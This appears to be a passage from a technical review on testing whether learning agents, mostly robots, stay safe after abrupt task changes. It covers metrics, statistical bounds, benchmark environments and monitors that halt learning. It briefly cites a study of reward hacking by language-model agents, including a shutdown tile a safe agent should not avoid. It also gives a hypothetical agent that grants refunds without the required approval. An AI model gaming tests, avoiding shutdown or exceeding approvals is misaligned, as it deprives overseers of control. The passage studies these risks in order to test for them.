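These findings concern memory that builds up or goes wrong, and they do not establish what happens after a change of task. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that research on agents that learn from experience has mostly kept them in a single environment. A change of task could make an agent's old notes unsafe. For example, an agent might note that customers are happiest when it grants refunds at once, then move to a department where refunds need approval. Following the old note would then lead it to grant refunds without approval.

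A developer can prepare for an abrupt change of task by labelling each of the agent's notes with the task it came from, then switching off the old notes when the task changes. The developer can then run the same safety tests on the agent with and without the old notes, and restore only those that do no harm.

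## Testing whether an agent stays safe while it learns

A robot that learns in service has people around it during every update, so its tester has to measure safety throughout learning, and above all in the steps after a change of task. A developer can instead test a language model between rounds of training, before anyone uses the new version.

### Running the test

The tester first writes down the cost limit for each task, the violation budget for each change and the longest acceptable recovery period, so that no one can later choose limits that the agent happens to meet. The agent then trains on its starting task until its cost stays within the limit, and the tester saves a copy of the agent.

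The test should change the dynamics, the goal and the safety requirement one at a time, because an agent that copes with one kind of change may fail on another. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) trained several algorithms to find a target in a 30-by-30 grid and changed one part of the task after 250 episodes. When stationary obstacles began to move, a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each action, recovered almost fully, while PPO suffered more than it did from any other change. When the agent's view of the grid shifted by one cell in each direction, DQN's success rate dropped sharply and PPO's only slightly. A test with only one of these changes would have favoured DQN or PPO depending on which change it used.

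It takes care to change an agent's task without also changing how heavily harm is penalized. To change the reward, Wibowo and colleagues cut the penalty for hitting an obstacle from 10 to 1 and raised the penalty for each move from 0.0001 to 0.1. The penalty for a collision had equaled that for 100,000 moves and now equaled that for ten, so the new reward also discouraged harm much less relative to movement. With a separate safety cost, a tester can move the target without changing that cost, or tighten the safety limit alone.

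Some changes should also be combined, because two changes can hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time. If it later starts on the left only 30% of the time but its camera image is also mirrored, the images still show it starting on the left 70% of the time. A detector that monitors only those images cannot detect either change until the agent moves.

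Before using a task change in a test, the tester should run the saved copy of the agent on the new task with learning switched off. If the copy's safety cost hardly rises, the change cannot be used to test whether the agent recovers safe behaviour. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation toolkit with a similar check, which measures how much reward a set of established policies gains or loses when the task changes.

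The test sequence should return to earlier tasks and include changes that are new to both the agent and its designers. Coursey and colleagues tuned their continual learning methods on the intact robot and the first damaged one, so damage was no longer new when the main runs began. A tester should hold back some changes until the designers have fixed every setting. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has two simple examples of changes in grid worlds: new obstacles across the agent's usual route, and a gate that was open in training but stays shut until the third step of the test.

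The agent then runs through each sequence twice with the same random seeds, once with the change points announced and once without. The difference in cost between the two runs measures the harm from late alarms, missed changes and false alarms. A control run with no change shows how many violations and alarms would have occurred anyway.

At every step, the tester records the current task, the cost, the action the policy proposed, the action the machine took, any alarm and whether the weights changed. Episode totals cannot show whether the violations came before the alarm, during relearning or under the backup controller.

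### What to report

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Total cost | Add up the cost of every step of learning, including steps under a backup |
| Violation rate after a change | For each number of steps *k*, find the share of changes with a violation *k* steps later |
| Worst burst | Find the highest violation rate in any window of a fixed length |
| Recovery period | Count the steps from the change until the agent meets its limit and keeps meeting it for a set time |
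| Forgetting of reward | Subtract the reward at the start of a return visit from the reward at the end of the previous visit |
| Forgetting of safety | Subtract the cost at the end of the previous visit from the cost at the start of the return visit |
| Interventions | Find the share of steps on which a backup or filter chose the action |

The violation rate after a change measures recovery from that change only if no other change interferes. Wibowo and colleagues therefore require a complete window before and after each change, with no other change in either window. The ASASC-NS tests did not meet this condition, because a typical window contained hundreds of changes.

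Averaging violations over a long window can make a short burst look harmless. Eighteen violations in a row are a rate of 100% over 18 steps but only 1.8% over 1,000. A tester should report the violation rate over windows of several lengths, starting with the length of the shortest burst that could hurt someone.

Smoothing has the same effect. Wibowo and colleagues plot success as an average over the last 50 episodes. On that curve, the first episode after a change can lower the success rate by at most two percentage points, even if the agent's chance of success has fallen from 100% to zero. The tester should calculate the immediate effect of a change from unsmoothed results, collected before the agent has learned anything from the new task.

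Wibowo and colleagues give agents that never recover a recovery time equal to the whole observation period. If half the agents recover after 2,000 steps and the rest have not recovered when observation ends at 10,000, the average is 6,000, the same as if every agent had recovered after 6,000 steps. Reporting the share of agents that recovered, along with those agents' recovery times, avoids this confusion.

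Combining the measures into one score can hide a loss of safety. The score proposed by Wibowo and colleagues includes a term that moves the average performance after a change towards the average before it. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 gets 0.63 for this term, while one that stays at 0.5 gets 0.5. If the scale measured safety, the agent that became less safe would score higher on this term.

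The tester can place the agent directly in old-task states where at least one action is unsafe and record what it chooses. This can show whether the agent has forgotten safe behaviour in states away from its usual route. In simulation, the tester can also switch off the backup and filter to see whether the policy is safe without them.

### Choosing a test environment

The established environments each cover part of this test:

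| Environment | Separate safety cost | Changes of task | What the tester has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | Yes | None built in | A sequence of changes |
| GUARD | Yes | None built in | A sequence of changes |
| Continual World | No | Goals | A safety cost, and changes in dynamics |
| Coursey and colleagues' three environments | Yes | Dynamics or goals | Changes in the safety cost and limit, and unannounced runs |
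| NS-Gym | No | Mainly dynamics | A safety cost |
| highway-env (merging task) | Tester calculates it from collisions and gaps | None built in | Changes in traffic |
| AI Safety Gridworlds (lava task) | No, lava lowers the reward | One, between training and test | A safety cost, and learning after the change |

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) offers eight types of simulated robot and 72 ready-made combinations of robot, task and constraint. Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe Safety-Gymnasium as rich in kinds of task but limited in the robots, constraints and goals available for locomotion. GUARD has no built-in sequence of tasks, but a tester could build one from its parts. For example, the tester could switch during training from "hazards", which are fixed danger zones, to "ghosts", which move towards the robot but follow the same cost rule. This would abruptly change the dynamics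 but not the goal or the cost rule.

Continual World trains a simulated robot arm on ten tasks in a row, which takes about 100 hours on an eight-core computer. Coursey and colleagues report that its developers no longer actively maintain it, so they built their Safe Continual World on Meta-World, the underlying suite, which is still updated. They also found that the type of algorithm they were studying could not reliably learn most of the ten tasks in the time allowed, even without a safety cost. Because an agent that can't learn a task reveals little about learning it safely, they put together a new sequence of three tasks that, according to earlier results, standard methods can learn within three million steps. The rule about the coffee mug is the same in all three tasks, and the speed limit for their damaged robots doesn't change either, so none of these environments tests a change in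 the safety requirement.

NS-Gym is well suited to comparing announced and unannounced changes. A tester can set when a quantity changes separately from how it changes, for example by doubling a pole's mass at a random step or letting gravity drift. The agent may receive no notice, a signal that something has changed, or both that signal and the size of the change. A planning agent can also receive an updated model. The published benchmarks measure only reward, and Keplinger and colleagues acknowledge that the range of environments is limited.

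Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ in highway-env under fixed traffic, traffic changes like those in training, and traffic changes held out from training. These three conditions are worth reusing, but the tester should also make the agent infer the traffic from its sensors, because LILAC+ read it from the simulator.

The lava task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is the narrowest of these tests. An agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge and is then tested with the bridge moved one cell up or down. It can pass by sensing the lava and steering around it, or by following a learned route that stays as far from the lava as possible. A pass therefore doesn't show that the agent noticed the change, and the task doesn't measure whether an agent stays safe while it relearns.

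The lava task is still difficult for some language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and tested four models without training them on the tasks. Their average scores on the lava task ranged from −55 to −7, where about 40 was possible. Smaller models trained on this task learned to do it well. If their training included the shifted layouts, their success is evidence that they learned those layouts, but not that they could handle unfamiliar ones.

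### Misleading passes

A robot can stay within a speed limit by barely moving. On Coursey and colleagues' robot arm, the method that violated the safety limits least completed only 1% of its tasks. The tester should set a minimum amount of useful work and compare the agent with one that does nothing. If the idle agent would also pass the safety test, passing is weak evidence of safe learning.

Safe behaviour can also be accidental. Another of the gridworlds has a tile, marked with the letter I, that may shut the agent down, and a safe agent should not try to avoid it. Çağatan and Zhao found that the language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached roughly the maximum safety score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. A tester can catch such accidents by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the letter on the tile.

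An average over the whole run hides a burst of violations even more than a long window does. If an agent breaks its limit on half of the first 1,000 steps after a change and never again in a run of a million steps, its average violation rate is only 0.05%.

Some scores depend on perfect knowledge of the change. Keplinger and colleagues tested agents that had to balance a pole while its mass kept changing. When agents received notice of the changes, one planning method earned the highest average reward, 1,392, while AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with search, earned 204. Without notice, AlphaZero did best with 251, and the planning method earned 109. The mass changed steadily in these runs, but an abrupt change can also reverse a ranking if one agent learns of it immediately and another has to detect it.

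A method's cost relative to a baseline can fall even as its violations rise. Zhao and colleagues divide each method's cost by that of TRPO, an algorithm that ignores safety. They report that most methods looked safer on this measure when ghosts replaced hazards, and conclude that safe learning methods are resilient to harder constraints. But TRPO's cost rose considerably with the ghosts. If TRPO's cost rises from 10 to 40 and a safe method's from 5 to 10, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25 even though the safe method's cost has doubled. Testers should always report the raw cost too.

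Finally, a wide spread in results makes a ranking of methods unreliable. On the damaged cheetah, Safe EWC had an average cost of 393 with a standard deviation of 452, and CPO had an average of 496 with a standard deviation of 110. If all of this variation came from the five seeds, the standard error of Safe EWC's average would be about 202, roughly twice the difference between the methods, so five new seeds could easily reverse their order.

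On the robot arm, the standard deviation of the cost exceeded its average for six of the seven methods. Since cost can't be negative, this usually means that a few results are far worse than the rest. These may come from one difficult task or from a few bad runs. The tester should publish every run separately for each task, so that readers can tell the difference and see the worst runs, which matter most for safety.

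### How many changes a claim requires

Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails after a change, for example by exceeding its violation budget. It passes *n* independent changes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

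| Changes passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Coursey and colleagues ran the cheetah and the ant with five seeds and seven changes per run, for 35 changes each. If a method passed all 35, the 3/*n* rule would support a claim that its failure rate is below about 9%. Supporting a claim of 1% would take about 300 changes without a failure, or 473 if one of them ended in failure.

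Testing this many changes is feasible in simulation. One cheetah run took four to six hours, so 43 runs, enough for 301 changes, would take 172 to 258 hours of computing for each method. An ant run took 12 to 14 hours, so the same number would take 516 to 602. Few teams can break a real robot 300 times, so most have to test most of the changes in simulation and use a smaller number of hardware tests to check that the simulated costs and recovery times are realistic.

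The bound applies only to the mixture of changes in the test. The cheetah's seven changes are of five kinds, and the intact robot loses its back leg only once per run. Five runs without a failure would therefore show only that the failure rate for that change is at most 45%. To claim a failure rate of at most 1% for each of the five kinds, a tester needs about 300 changes of each, or 1,500 in total.

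Changes within one run are also not fully independent. The same network goes through all of them, so an unlucky start or a bad habit can affect every later recovery. The network may also lose plasticity, and what it learned after one change alters how it responds to the next. A standard correction reduces the number of changes to an effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

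Here *m* is the number of changes per run and ρ is the correlation between results in the same run. With seven changes per run and a correlation of 0.5, 35 changes count as only about nine independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 8.2% to about 29%. A test without failures gives no estimate of ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each run as a single result. Five runs without a failure support only the claim that fewer than 45% of runs would contain one. Runs can also be related to each other if they share a random seed. The LILAC+ results came from 30 runs but only ten seeds.

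The best remedy depends on the claim. To show that a learning method is safe, a tester should train many agents separately and can give each a single change. To show that one particular agent is safe, the tester can save it just before a change and start hundreds of trials from that copy, each with a randomly chosen change and a new random seed. These trials are independent for that agent, and they avoid repeating its earlier training. But the result applies only to the saved version, so the tester has to repeat the test as the agent learns. Long runs with many changes are still necessary to measure forgetting and lost plasticity.

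### When to accept the agent and when to stop it

A reviewer can accept an agent for learning in service if it meets all of these criteria without being told of the changes:

- For each kind of change, the 95% upper bound on the chance of exceeding the violation budget is below the agreed level. Under a hard limit, a single violation counts as a failure.
- No burst exceeds the agreed rate at any of the window lengths.
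- The agent recovers within the agreed period after every change, and the backup keeps the machine within its limits until then.
- When an old task returns, the agent meets that task's limit from the first steps.
- The agent does the agreed minimum of useful work, and the backup and filter choose no more than an agreed share of its actions.
- The backup passes the same changes on its own, with the learned policy switched off.

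The agreed level should reflect how many changes the robots will face. If 100 robots each go through ten changes a year, a failure rate of 1% per change means about ten failures a year. That may be tolerable if a failure means spilled coffee, but not if it means an injury.

Passing the test doesn't remove the need to watch the agent in use. A monitor that is separate from the learned policy should halt learning if:

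- the machine breaks a hard limit;
- violations since the last change are close to using up the budget;
- recovery takes longer than the accepted period;
- the backup cannot bring the machine back to its safe region, or no action passes the filter;
- a new alarm sounds before the agent has recovered from the last change, unless the test included changes that close together;
- sensor readings fall outside the conditions covered by the test;
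- the change detector, the cost sensor or the log stops working.

The monitor should start handing control to the backup before the violation budget runs out, because the handover takes time. If the budget is 100 violations and the handover takes 20 steps, each of which could add a violation, the monitor should start it at 80 violations.

Freezing the weights alone would leave a half-adapted policy controlling the machine, so the monitor should also switch control to the backup. The backup stops the machine safely, first moving it to a place where it can stop if necessary. The last accepted policy is a suitable replacement only if the conditions in which it passed the test have returned. Before learning resumes, engineers should use the log to find the change that caused the problem, add it to the test and run the test again.
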